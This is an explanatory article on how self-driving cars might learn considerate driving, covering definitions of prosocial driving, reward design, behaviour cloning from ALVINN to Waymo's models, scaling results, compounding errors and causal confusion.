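# Teaching self-driving cars considerate conduct by human example, instruction and restricted roads

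## What counts as considerate driving, and how can a car be taught it?

A self-driving car uses software to do some or all of the driving. The software detects the road and the people on it, plans a path, and steers, brakes and accelerates. Most research on how these cars should behave has concerned safety, efficiency, comfort and energy use. Less of it looks at how they treat everyone else on the road, such as whether they let other drivers merge or give a slow pedestrian time to cross. Developers shape this conduct mainly by training the software on recordings of human driving, having people correct or instruct it, and keeping the car to roads and conditions it can handle.

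Suppose two lanes of slow traffic narrow to one before some roadworks. A self-driving car is in the lane that continues, and just ahead a driver in the closing lane is signalling to move across. The car could close up to the vehicle in front and make the other driver wait, slow down and leave a gap, or stop and let five cars in. At walking pace all three are safe, and ordinarily none breaks a law, but they treat people differently. Letting in five cars, for example, is generous to those drivers but delays everyone behind.

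People disagree about who is being rude when a lane closes. In a survey of 500 British drivers by Dick Lovett, a chain of car dealers, reported by Auto Express, 69% thought it rude to stay in the closing lane until the last moment, and about a third said they tried to keep out drivers who did. Official British advice, however, recommends taking turns where traffic is very slow and it is safe to do so. A car dealer's survey is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the drivers who block late mergers believe they are defending good manners.

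### Four standards of conduct

The most basic standard is avoiding harm, which means that a car should not hit anyone or create dangers that other people have to escape. Safety and considerate driving overlap. *Is it safe for self-driving cars to hit the road yet?* (2024), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, counts attentive, social and predictable driving as part of safety, alongside avoiding collisions. This makes practical sense because, as *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) points out, a car that is physically safe but socially awkward can confuse people or provoke them into risky responses.

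Considerate driving is a separate standard from obeying the law, and the law leaves gaps. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, note that phrases such as "due care" and "reasonable consideration" depend on the driver using discretion. In Britain, driving without reasonable consideration for others is an offence, so a driver who persistently blocked a merge might break the law just by being discourteous.

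Courtesy and cooperation apply when nobody is in danger and no rule settles what to do. *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) separates "safety-centric" behaviour, which directly affects the chance of an injury, from "socially-aware" behaviour, which has no clear injury risk. Four of its seven authors work at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The paper puts safety first, so safe driving can be good even if it is discourteous, but courtesy never makes unsafe driving good. By this standard, braking hard on a fast road to let someone out of a side street is not good driving.

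Considerate driving also includes care for people who are vulnerable or in difficulty. Under Rule 147 of *The Official Highway Code*, the British guide for road users, drivers should be considerate towards everyone, "especially those requiring extra care". Courtesy can treat everyone alike, as when cars from two lanes take turns, but care has to allow for people's different needs. Strict turn-taking may give too little room to a cyclist whose lane has run out, or too little time to a learner who has just stalled.

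These standards can conflict on an ordinary commute. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts about an automated car stuck behind a cyclist moving at half its speed. The passenger has a meeting to get to, solid double yellow lines forbid crossing, and the opposite lane is empty for the moment. The experts consistently put safety first. They were flexible about the lines, depending on the context, and traded off efficiency, comfort and public acceptance.

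Members of the public seemed stricter than the experts about a similar case. Reed and colleagues analysed 1,502 British responses to statements about a self-driving bus, on a scale from 0 (completely disagree) to 10. On average, respondents agreed that the bus should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic, for example by crossing double white lines to pass a cyclist (7.68), but that it should break them to avoid a collision (7.32). The two groups' questions differed too much for a direct comparison, but both groups would let safety override the law.

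### Prosocial and socially compliant driving

Traffic psychologists call considerate driving "prosocial driving". *The Prosocial and Aggressive Driving Inventory (PADI)* (Harris, Houston and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a pattern of safe behaviour that can protect passengers, pedestrians and other drivers, and that "promotes effective cooperation with others in the driving environment". It therefore includes accommodating other people as well as not hitting them. The definition doesn't depend on what the driver feels or intends, so someone who slows down near a school for fear of a fine drives just as prosocially as someone who slows down out of concern for the children. This means the idea can be applied to machines without first settling whether a car can care about anyone.

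Harris and colleagues turned the definition into a questionnaire and asked 1,217 American students how often they did each of 17 prosocial and 12 aggressive driving behaviors. The aggressive items include both sides of the contested merge: following the car in front closely to keep another vehicle out, and merging even when another driver tries to close the gap. Scores on the prosocial and aggressive scales shared less than 15% of their variation, so a driver who is not aggressive is not necessarily prosocial.

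Students with higher prosocial scores also reported fewer accidents, although all of this evidence relies on self-reports from mostly young drivers. A bigger limitation here is that most of the prosocial items concern caution and rules, such as obeying signs and keeping a safe distance, so a careful driver who never let anyone in could score well. Other questionnaires cover courtesy more fully. *Effects of personality traits on bus drivers' prosocial and aggressive behaviours* describes the Chinese version, in which prosocial behaviour means taking the initiative to give way and cooperating well. *The relationship between personalities and self-report positive driving behavior* covers a scale of positive driving that includes watching for puddles to avoid splashing pedestrians.

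Engineers more often use the term socially compliant driving. In *Toward developing socially compliant automated vehicles*, Dong, van Arem and Farah (2025) reviewed the research and surveyed 90 experts in 29 countries, only one of whom was from the United States. Following Schwarting and others, they define the term as driving predictably and as surrounding road users expect when interests conflict and people must negotiate. This typically happens at roundabouts, merges and turns across oncoming traffic. The expectations include local customs and informal cues as well as written rules.

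The two definitions can recommend different actions, because prosocial driving is defined by what benefits other people and compliant driving by what they expect. In a city where nobody opens a gap, a car that closes up does what everyone expects, so it is arguably compliant, but it is not prosocial. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri between empirical expectations, which are beliefs about what people will do, and normative expectations, which are beliefs about what they ought to do. Most of us expect some drivers to speed and also think they shouldn't. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues tie good driving to normative expectations. Recordings of traffic contain only what people actually did, which makes it difficult to teach good conduct from them.

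### How the software produces a manoeuvre

Perception is the software that turns signals from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of the scene, such as a car to the left, four metres ahead, with its indicator flashing. The driving policy turns that description into a planned path or a control action, such as gentle braking. Some developers build these as separate modules, while others train one large network to do nearly everything. The distinction still helps engineers when a car behaves badly. If the car closes the gap on a driver who is signalling to move in, perception may have missed the indicator, or the policy may have given it no weight, and each fault needs a different repair.

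A policy can learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of people driving, or from rewards, which are numbers that score outcomes. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions over many attempts, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the actions that earned more reward. Trial and error among real people would injure some of them, so developers do this mostly in simulation, a computer model of roads and traffic.

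Training gives a driving policy no incentive to learn behaviour that the reward leaves out. Suppose a designer gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts a thousand for a crash. At the roadworks, closing the gap gains the car ten metres, or ten points, with no penalty, so training favours shutting the other driver out. Now suppose the designer also subtracts two points for every second the other driver has to wait, and closing the gap makes that driver wait six seconds. Closing the gap now scores ten minus twelve, so giving way is better by two points. If the penalty is only one point per second, closing the gap is better by four. The traffic itself doesn't determine the right penalty, so somebody has to choose it or estimate it, perhaps from how much weight human drivers give to others' outcomes relative to their own, which psychologists call social value orientation.

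Much research does not yet address considerate driving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey of work in the CARLA driving simulator, found that most systems are trained to complete the task, with no explicit check even that they follow traffic rules. The simulated road users were also too alike, showing little of the variation in habits and culture found among real drivers.

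Developers test a policy in two broad ways. In an open-loop test, they feed it a recording of the scene at the roadworks and measure how far its planned path departs from what the human driver did. The recording does not react, so the merging car moves into its gap even if the policy would have closed it. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next, so the other car may brake or force its way in. Closed-loop tests are more informative because courtesy depends on how people respond to each other, provided that the simulated drivers respond roughly as real ones would. Even so, according to eDriving's *New study highlights a gap in current automated driving system regulations*, which summarises a report by the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, neither simulations nor road trials as now run are well suited to finding social flaws, and regulators do not yet require automated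 systems to drive socially.

### Imitation, instruction and restriction

Imitation learning is any training that makes a policy reproduce demonstrated behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains the policy to predict the human's action from the situation. If drivers in the recordings usually ease off when someone signals at the end of a lane, the policy should learn to do the same without anyone writing a rule about merging. Reed and colleagues object that a system trained this way picks up the behaviour without the values behind it, and so has no principle to apply in a new situation. By Harris and colleagues' definition, the missing values would not matter as long as the behaviour was right, so the disagreement is over what happens in situations the recordings don't cover.

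Supervised instruction means that people tell the system what it should do, or should have done. For example, a test driver takes over when the car is about to stop another driver from merging, a reviewer watches two versions of a merge and marks the better one, or an engineer writes a rule that the car must leave a gap in slow traffic. Human learners get similar help from a driving instructor, but they already have social skills when they start.

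The term "supervised instruction" can be confusing, because behaviour cloning is technically a kind of supervised learning. In machine learning, "supervised" means only that each training example includes the answer, which here is what the driver did in a given scene. In supervised instruction, people judge or direct the car's own behaviour. A motorist who lets someone in while cameras record the trip has supplied a demonstration, perhaps without knowing it, whereas a test driver who brakes because the car failed to let someone in has corrected the car. Engineers may later add that correction to the demonstrations and clone it too, but unlike the others, it marks a place where the car went wrong.

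The developer specifies where and when the car may drive (its operational design domain). Restricting the roads reduces the number of situations the car has to handle, but doesn't teach it anything. For example, a car that stays out of roadworks doesn't have to handle this merge. Some of the experts Dong and colleagues surveyed recommended starting on highways and provincial roads and moving into cities later, because interactions with other people are more complex there.

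### Driver assistance and driverless cars

All of these methods apply both to cars with a person at the wheel and to cars without one, and the two are easy to confuse. NatCen's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review for the British transport ministry, describes driver assistance as helping drivers without replacing them. The usual scale, from the engineering body SAE, runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere. At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the person must watch continuously and remains responsible for the driving. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must take over when the system signals. A Level 4 car drives itself without requiring anyone to take over, but only within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed to handle.

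For considerate conduct, the important distinction is between cars that a person must watch and cars with no driver. When a Level 2 car lets somebody merge, the software may have done it or the person may have touched the brake. An onlooker cannot tell which, so a good record for such cars partly reflects their owners' manners. The person can also wave another driver through, or notice that someone at the kerb looks lost. In a car with no driver, the software has to do all of this itself. Ten experts interviewed by Dong and colleagues thought that most current automated cars still struggled with this and could not reliably interpret a waving hand, or the slight slowing by which one driver offers another the right of way.

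## How does a car learn to drive by copying people?

In behaviour cloning, a policy learns to drive by predicting what human drivers do. How much it learns of their manners depends on which drives the developers record, what information they give the policy and what they train it to predict.

### From recorded drives to a policy

Developers first fit cars with cameras, and often radar and laser scanners, and log what the human driver does. The chip maker NVIDIA collected about 72 hours of driving for the network in Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues' *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016). It encouraged its drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as they usually did.

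Engineers then choose which recordings to keep, which limits what the policy can learn. NVIDIA wanted a car that followed its lane, so it discarded every clip of a lane change or a turn. For *ChauffeurNet*, a Waymo project, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) removed segments in which the car stood still for long periods. Some of those segments may have shown drivers waiting for somebody else.

The next step is to pair each situation with what the human did. For *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo turned 447,000 hours of driving into 541 million overlapping examples, each with five seconds of history and the eleven seconds that followed. The history covers the road layout, the traffic lights, and the position, direction, speed and size of nearby road users, but leaves out indicators and hand signals. A network with these inputs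 can't learn how people respond to a car's indicator, though it can learn how they respond when the car edges into the next lane as its own lane ends.

Developers also have to decide what the policy should output. NVIDIA's 2016 network produced a single steering command, the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero when the car goes straight. ChauffeurNet produced a path of ten points covering the next two seconds, and a separate controller converted the path into steering and acceleration. The network of Baniodeh and colleagues produces motion tokens, each of which stands for a small movement from a fixed list. It builds a path one token at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence.

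Training then adjusts the network to make the human's actions as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ)

Here N is the number of examples, sᵢ is the situation in example i, and aᵢ is what the human did in it. θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and p(aᵢ | sᵢ; θ) is the probability that the network, with those numbers, assigns to the human's action. Σᵢ means adding over all the examples, so the loss, L, is an average penalty. With natural logarithms, the penalty for an example is 0.22 if the network assigned the human's action a probability of 80%, 2.3 if 10%, and 4.6 if 1%.

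The same formula works for a sequence of tokens. The probability of a whole path is the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Baniodeh and colleagues apply this to eight road users at once, so their network learns to predict both the merging driver and the car that might let that driver in.

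The penalty depends only on the probability the network assigned to the human's action. For the same probability, the penalty is the same whether the wrong prediction would have delayed a parcel van by a second or knocked down a cyclist. If the policy becomes considerate, it is because the drivers were considerate and the inputs included whatever they were responding to.

### Left, right or straight into it

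A network that outputs one number, such as a steering command, usually trains on squared error instead, as NVIDIA's 2016 network did. Squared error is the difference between the network's output and the human's action, multiplied by itself. It is a special case of the negative log-likelihood, which follows from the bell curve formula in Santana's *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). If the network's probabilities form a bell curve centred on its output μ with a fixed spread σ, the penalty for a human action a is (a − μ)²/(2σ²) plus a constant, so minimising the squared error also minimises the loss. Training on squared error therefore amounts to assuming that people's actions cluster around one best action.

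This assumption fails when good drivers do different things. Suppose a large branch has fallen in the middle of a wide one-way street. Half the demonstrators pass 1.5 metres to the left of it and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. Write left as −1.5 and right as +1.5, and let the network predict a position m. Its average squared error is

½(m + 1.5)² + ½(m − 1.5)² = m² + 2.25

which is lowest when m is zero. The network therefore learns to drive straight into the branch, which no demonstrator did. Always passing on the left would be perfectly safe, but its average error would be 4.5, twice as high as for hitting the branch.

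If the network gives separate probabilities to left, straight on and right, the loss is lowest, at about 0.69, when left and right get 50% each and straight on gets 0%. Giving left 100% would make the penalty infinite for every driver who went right, so training leads the network to give both directions some probability. The car must still pick one and stick to it. Motion tokens help it do so because the probability of each movement depends on the movements before it, so a path that has started to the left will probably continue that way.

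Real recordings seldom split so evenly, and other details, such as which side has more room, would usually tip the prediction one way. Some developers also tell the network which manoeuvre to make. The single-path network in Naumann, Gu and colleagues' *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), another NVIDIA study, is given a command to turn or change lanes because it could not otherwise determine which was intended. However, navigation systems don't give commands for steering around a fallen branch.

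Averaging can cause the same problem with courtesy. Suppose half the drivers at the roadworks leave a gap of 12 metres and the other half close up to 2 metres. The average is 7 metres, which looks like an invitation to pull in but is a tight fit for a car. A model of the whole distribution would keep both habits instead of averaging them, but it would not favour the kinder one.

### From ALVINN to ChauffeurNet

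Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) described a small neural network that steered a converted van at Carnegie Mellon University. Pomerleau trained this first version on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a person's driving. Each picture was paired with the direction that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. The van could then follow a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Training took half an hour, whereas colleagues using conventional methods had needed many months of programming and tuning to reach similar performance.

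The network had 45 outputs for direction, from sharp left to sharp right, so it could represent more than one option. At a fork it sometimes indicated both branches, and the steering often swung between them because there was no mechanism for keeping to one branch.

A later version did learn from a human driver. In Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, each training example paired the latest camera image with the direction the person was steering at that moment. After about five minutes of human driving at 4 miles per hour, the van could drive itself at up to 20 miles per hour, its top speed. People kept to the middle of the road, so they never showed the network how to get back there. To fix this, Pomerleau added 14 shifted and rotated copies of each image, with the steering corrected to match.

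He also found that a network could copy a driver's actions correctly while relying on the wrong feature of the scene. One network learned to drive along a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. When it drove the other way, it swerved from side to side because it had been relying on the ditch, which was now on the left.

NVIDIA revived the approach with more data and a much larger network. Its 2016 system turned images from one camera directly into steering, a method called end-to-end learning. On a typical drive in New Jersey, it steered about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road to another. It also drove 10 miles on a busy highway without anyone taking over.

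According to Bojarski, Chen and colleagues' *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), the original PilotNet system used the car's adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle in front, to control its speed. Human drivers had taught the system where to steer, but not when to slow down and let someone in.

NVIDIA gradually moved away from pure copying. It trained its system to produce a path instead of a steering command, at first using the path the human had driven. Using that path with artificially shifted images led to poor driving on the road, so the company had people mark the lane edges and used the line midway between them as the target. By 2020 the best version averaged about 500 kilometres on highways between takeovers, compared with about 10 for early versions. NVIDIA had changed much else by then, including the amount of data, so the improvement can't all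 be attributed to the marked lanes.

Waymo's ChauffeurNet had a harder task because it had to deal with traffic. It was given a simplified overhead picture of the scene, with other road users drawn as boxes, and it learned from about 60 days of expert driving. Simple copying worked well for following lanes and for stopping at stop signs and red lights. Bansal and colleagues then simulated 20 variations of a two-way street with a car parked at the side. The policy that only copied hit the parked car in about half of them and sometimes got stuck behind it.

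Part of the reason was that the expert drivers had not hit anything, so the recordings contained no collisions to learn from. Small errors can also build up and carry a car into situations the recordings don't cover. Bansal and colleagues nudged some of the recorded paths off course, which produced artificial collisions, and added penalties for overlapping another road user or leaving the road. They also switched off the reward for matching the human for a random half of the examples. The final version hit the parked car in about 10% of the variations, in some of which the self-driving car started too fast to steer round it.

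The final version drove far better than the version trained only to copy people, even though it matched recordings of ordinary expert driving less closely. Similarity to human driving in an open-loop test was therefore a poor guide to how well the car drove.

ChauffeurNet later drove a minivan on a private test track, but it did not replace the existing planner in Waymo's cars. Waymo's *Learning to Drive* (2018) explained that this planner combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, and that a fully learned replacement would have to meet a very high standard. Bansal and colleagues thought that highly interactive situations such as merging might need reinforcement learning as well.

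### What developers do with human driving now

Waymo still starts from human examples. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, slides from a 2025 talk, describes a first stage in which the model learns to copy what the expert did. A later stage adjusts the model towards human preferences, because copying alone can produce undesirable or even unsafe behaviour.

Waymo now prefers a few large models to many small ones. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that this lets the models learn what is relevant from the data, rather than rely on "brittle human priors", the assumptions that engineers build in. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows a model that takes in camera, laser, radar and text data and produces driving actions and predictions about other road users. It therefore has far more information than the boxes and speeds that Baniodeh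 and colleagues used, perhaps including whether a car's indicator is flashing. The same underlying model also supports Waymo's simulator and its system for judging driving, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025).

Waymo uses a separate layer in the car to check each proposed path before the car follows it, rather than relying on one network to do everything. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, says that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. He may be right, but Waymo has a commercial interest in saying that competitors have no quicker way to catch up.

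Tesla has gone further towards a single network. Its 2024 release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system despite the name, described one end-to-end network for city streets, trained on millions of video clips. Wayve, a British developer, also favours end-to-end learning. Baniodeh and colleagues note that it used 4,700 hours of driving for GAIA-1, a 2023 model that generates driving video. These statements predate both companies' current systems, so they are weak evidence of what the companies train on today.

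In NVIDIA's 2025 study, Naumann and colleagues used more than 8,000 hours of the company's own recordings from over ten countries. They kept the network simple because they wanted to measure the effect of adding data rather than build the best possible driving system.

To teach considerate driving by example, it would help to know how the recorded drivers treated other people. Waymo reports in its study that its demonstrations came from safety drivers, the employees who sit at the wheel of test cars, and included no miles in which the car drove itself. Its summary of the dataset gives the number of clips, road users, hours, miles and training examples, but not how often the drivers gave way. Naumann and colleagues break their data down by road type, light, weather and manoeuvre, but they don't include a measure of courtesy either. Both studies trained research models, so neither shows how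 much the software that customers use was trained on human driving.

### Does more human driving make a better driver?

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 networks of different sizes to see how performance grew with computing power. The loss fell smoothly along a curve of the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

where C is the amount of computing used in training, a and b are constants fitted to the results (b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows), and L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches. Making the best use of ten times as much computing would take a network about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples. The best networks were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computing power, which makes them easier to run in a car.

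Baniodeh and colleagues mainly suspect that the floor comes from the limited data, the overlap between examples and the basic description of each scene. It may also exist because some human choices can't be predicted from the scene. If drivers choose at random which side of the fallen branch to pass, no amount of computing can bring the loss below 0.69.

The larger networks also did better in closed-loop simulation, where failures fell as computing grew. A scenario counted as a failure if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A car might therefore fail for stopping to let several others in where the human had let in one. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that they didn't test a wide enough range of computing to establish a law for driving performance.

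In these tests the car's assertiveness came partly from imitating people and partly from a bonus for progress, which the researchers adjusted after the networks had learned from the recordings. At each step the policy generated 128 possible paths and chose one that was close to the others, with the bonus favoring paths that made more progress. The researchers set the size of the bonus separately for each network, so that the ratio of cases where the car went much further than the human to cases where it fell well behind was about the same for all of them. This made the comparison between network sizes fairer.

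NVIDIA's results were less encouraging. Naumann and colleagues trained networks on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and measured how far the predicted position was from the human's after three seconds. Accuracy kept improving with more data, but each further gain of the same size took more hours than the last. They estimated that the smaller of their two networks would need about 4,000 more hours to cut its error by 1%, and about 273,000 more to cut it by 5%. The larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's best result.

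In closed-loop simulation, however, the improvement stopped at 256 hours. On highways with little traffic, the cars drove about a kilometre on average before leaving the road, and neither more data nor a larger planning component helped. The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other, because the networks' inputs, the simulators and the measures of failure all differed. Waymo's networks received a tidy description of the scene, including its recent history, while NVIDIA's worked from current camera images. More human driving data evidently helps some designs much more than others.

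The kind of driving recorded matters as well as the amount. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of NVIDIA's data and lane changes only 3%, and performance on lane changes improved more slowly as the data grew. According to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024) that used 30,000 hours of driving found that adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones. Awkward merges and confused pedestrians are a small part of most journeys, so developers who want courteous cars may need to seek them out.

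Another way to get more examples is to learn from everyone else on the road. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some networks only on the other road users that Waymo's cars had observed, and the networks still predicted the Waymo car's own driving reasonably well. Ten observed miles were worth about as much as 2 or 3 demonstrated miles. All the observations came from Waymo's cars, so data from elsewhere might be worth less. Observing other road users would be a very cheap way to collect examples of local habits, but nobody selects or trains those road users.

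### The case for copying

The best argument for imitation is that people know how to drive but can't fully explain how they do it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. A driver who lets someone merge may ease off slightly, early enough for the other person to notice but not so sharply that the car behind has to brake. The law leaves these details to the driver. Few people could say how much they slow down, or how the right amount changes with rain, a lorry behind or a hesitant learner in front, yet many do it well every day.

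Recordings can capture this skill without anyone having to describe it. They can also capture differences between places, so a network's training data will include the local custom, whether drivers in that city take strict turns or negotiate by creeping forward. Engineers writing rules by hand would first have to notice each custom and then put numbers on it.

There is good evidence for part of this argument. In the 2020 NVIDIA paper, Bojarski and colleagues argue that handwritten rules fail where people can't articulate them. Their system handled a snow-covered road that they think would have been extremely difficult for a rule-based system. ALVINN's half-hour of training is further evidence. But these examples concern seeing and following a road. The argument probably extends to manners, which also depend on subtle cues and timing, though neither experiment tested that.

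ChauffeurNet also shows that a rule can be easy to state but hard to learn from examples. "Don't hit parked cars" is a simple rule, but 60 days of expert driving did not teach it reliably. Copying is most useful for conduct that is hard to describe but common in the recordings, such as the timing of an ordinary merge. It is much less useful for conduct that the recordings rarely show, even when the rule is obvious.

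Tacit knowledge is also hard to check once a network has learned it. Bojarski and colleagues accept that high performance means giving up the ability to explain a network's behaviour in detail. An engineer can read a rule about leaving gaps and object to it, but to find out how a network leaves gaps, the engineer has to test the car in many different merges.

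## Why does a car that copies good drivers still make mistakes, and does practice in simulation cure them?

A policy trained by behaviour cloning learns from situations that human drivers got into. When it makes a mistake, it can end up in a situation no demonstrator faced, where its next action is more likely to be wrong. It can also learn the right action for the wrong reason. Practice in simulation reduces both faults because the policy also learns from the consequences of its own actions. But a car that practises only with other simulated cars can pick up habits that people on the road don't expect.

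### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a car trained to copy good drivers reaches the roadworks and brakes half a second late for a driver moving into its lane. The other driver, unsure what to expect, has stopped halfway across. The good drivers braked in time, so the recordings contain few scenes like this and the policy has had little training for them. A wrong action, such as creeping forward, then produces a scene even less like the recordings.

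Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the drive. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the result as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + εT²

Here T is the number of steps in the drive, and each step gets a score from 0 (nothing wrong) to 1 (as bad as possible). J(π*) is the human driver's expected total score and J(π) is the policy's. ε is the policy's error rate, meaning the average probability that it chooses a different action from the human in the situations human drivers got into.

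Until its first mistake, the policy does what the human would have done, so it stays in familiar situations. The chance that it makes a mistake within T steps is therefore at most εT. In the worst case, it never recovers and receives a penalty of 1 at every step from then on. There are at most T such steps, so the expected extra penalty is at most εT × T = εT².

If a car has an error rate of 0.001 per step, its chance of making a mistake in a 100-step drive (ten seconds at ten decisions a second) is at most 0.1. The penalty after a mistake is at most 100, so the expected extra penalty is at most 10. If mistakes had no effect on what came next, it would be only 0.1. Doubling the drive to 200 steps would raise the bound from 10 to 40, but would only double the 0.1 to 0.2.

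The extra cost reaches 10 only if the mistakes come at the very beginning. A policy with a 10% chance of going wrong at the first step, and no chance later, has an average error rate of 0.001 and an expected cost of 10 if it never recovers. If the chance is 0.001 at every step, the expected cost is about 4.9, because a late mistake affects fewer steps.

Most slips don't ruin the rest of a drive. A car that drifts ten centimetres to the left can usually steer back. Ross and colleagues show that if the human driver could correct any mistake at an extra cost of at most u, the policy's extra cost is at most uεT. With u = 5, that is 0.5 instead of 10. But for this bound, ε has to be the error rate in the situations that the policy itself gets into, and recordings of good drivers contain few of those. Their method, DAgger, therefore has an expert label the right action in those situations, which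 makes it a form of human correction.

### When longer drives matter less, and when they matter more

The quadratic bound made cloning look fundamentally weak on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that it often isn't, provided that developers train on the negative log-likelihood. Training on this loss fits whole drives and not just separate moments. Foster and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most about

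T log|Π| / n

where n is the number of recorded drives and |Π| is the number of different policies that training could choose between. The older analysis gives T² log|Π| / n. If log|Π| / n is 0.01, the new bound for a 100-step drive is about 1, while the old one is 100, which is the worst possible cost and therefore no guarantee at all. If the total cost of a drive has a fixed limit, for example because only a crash counts, the length of the drive drops out completely.

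Foster and colleagues' result is compatible with Ross and Bagnell's, which takes the error rate per step as given. In Foster and colleagues' setting, that rate can fall as drives get longer, because longer recordings contain more information.

The improvement depends on several conditions. The policy must use the same network at every step, as driving policies normally do. The main analysis also assumes that the network can represent the human's behaviour exactly, which a network without information about indicators can't do. The bound above also applies only to an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. When the expert's choices vary, as human drivers' choices do, quadratic growth can return, though it need not where mistakes are easy to recover from.

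Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. As the theory predicts, the gap between the clone's performance and the expert's did not grow with the length of the task. But the expert was another computer policy, which probably gives more consistent demonstrations than people do. The researchers also accept that the instability engineers see in cloned policies is likely to be real, and that existing theory is too coarse to explain it.

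Steering creates a further difficulty because it is continuous. A network can exactly match a choice between "wait" and "go", but its steering angle will almost always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. If an error of one centimetre grew by 5% at each step, it would reach 1.3 metres after 100 steps and 173 metres after 200.

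The trouble arises because recordings don't show how a system responds to actions the expert never took. The proof uses two systems that are impossible to tell apart from the available recordings, but the corrections that stabilise one destabilise the other. A policy that did nothing would be stable in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth, simple policy that imitates the expert closely risks destabilising one of the two systems.

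Simchowitz and colleagues also tested several policies on a system they built to be difficult. Cloning with squared error suffered badly from growing errors. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, did better, and it improved further when it carried out four or eight actions before reacting to anything new. Over time, however, every learned policy did worse than sending no commands at all.

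These worst cases show that such systems exist, but they don't show that a car on an ordinary road is one of them. According to the same theory, simple cloning works without much build-up of error if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert's own corrections keep the system stable. This helps explain why Pomerleau's shifted camera images and ChauffeurNet's nudged paths were useful.

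### Braking because the brake light is on

A network can also predict a driver's braking accurately without using what made the driver brake. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine a network that sees the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, braking and the light nearly always go together, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network is driving and a pedestrian steps out, the light is off because the car hasn't braked yet, so the car keeps going. A network that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians instead, and it drives well.

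Because of this fault, called causal confusion, extra information can make a policy worse. De Haan and colleagues showed this by adding a small symbol to the screen of the video game Pong showing the player's previous action. The network with the symbol predicted the expert's moves better on recordings it hadn't seen, but scored fewer points when it played. Pomerleau's network that steered by a ditch had a similar problem thirty years earlier.

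A car's own recent movement can act like the brake light. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and others in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, which compared networks with and without a history of the car's position. The network with the history predicted human driving better, but it covered about half the distance and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for the network without it. The results varied widely, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

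*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes two common versions of the fault. In the copycat problem, a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. In the inertia problem, a policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. The inertia problem could easily look like good manners. Suppose the recorded drivers often stop to let people cross. In most frames where the car is stopped, it is still stopped a moment later, so the network can do well by predicting that it will stay stopped. The car then waits for a pedestrian and keeps waiting after she has reached the pavement.

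Researchers disagree about whether causality is the right explanation. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that de Haan and colleagues confuse causality with covariate shift, the difference between the situations in the recordings and those the policy's own actions create. It argues that the policy relies on features that predict human actions well but feed its own errors back to it, and that the remedy is to measure the shift and adjust for it. The paper accepts that the causal account is right when the data omit something that influenced the human driver, and even unlimited recordings would not fix the policy then. Developers should therefore collect or reweight data if the problem is covariate shift, but find the missing information or run experiments if the problem is causal.

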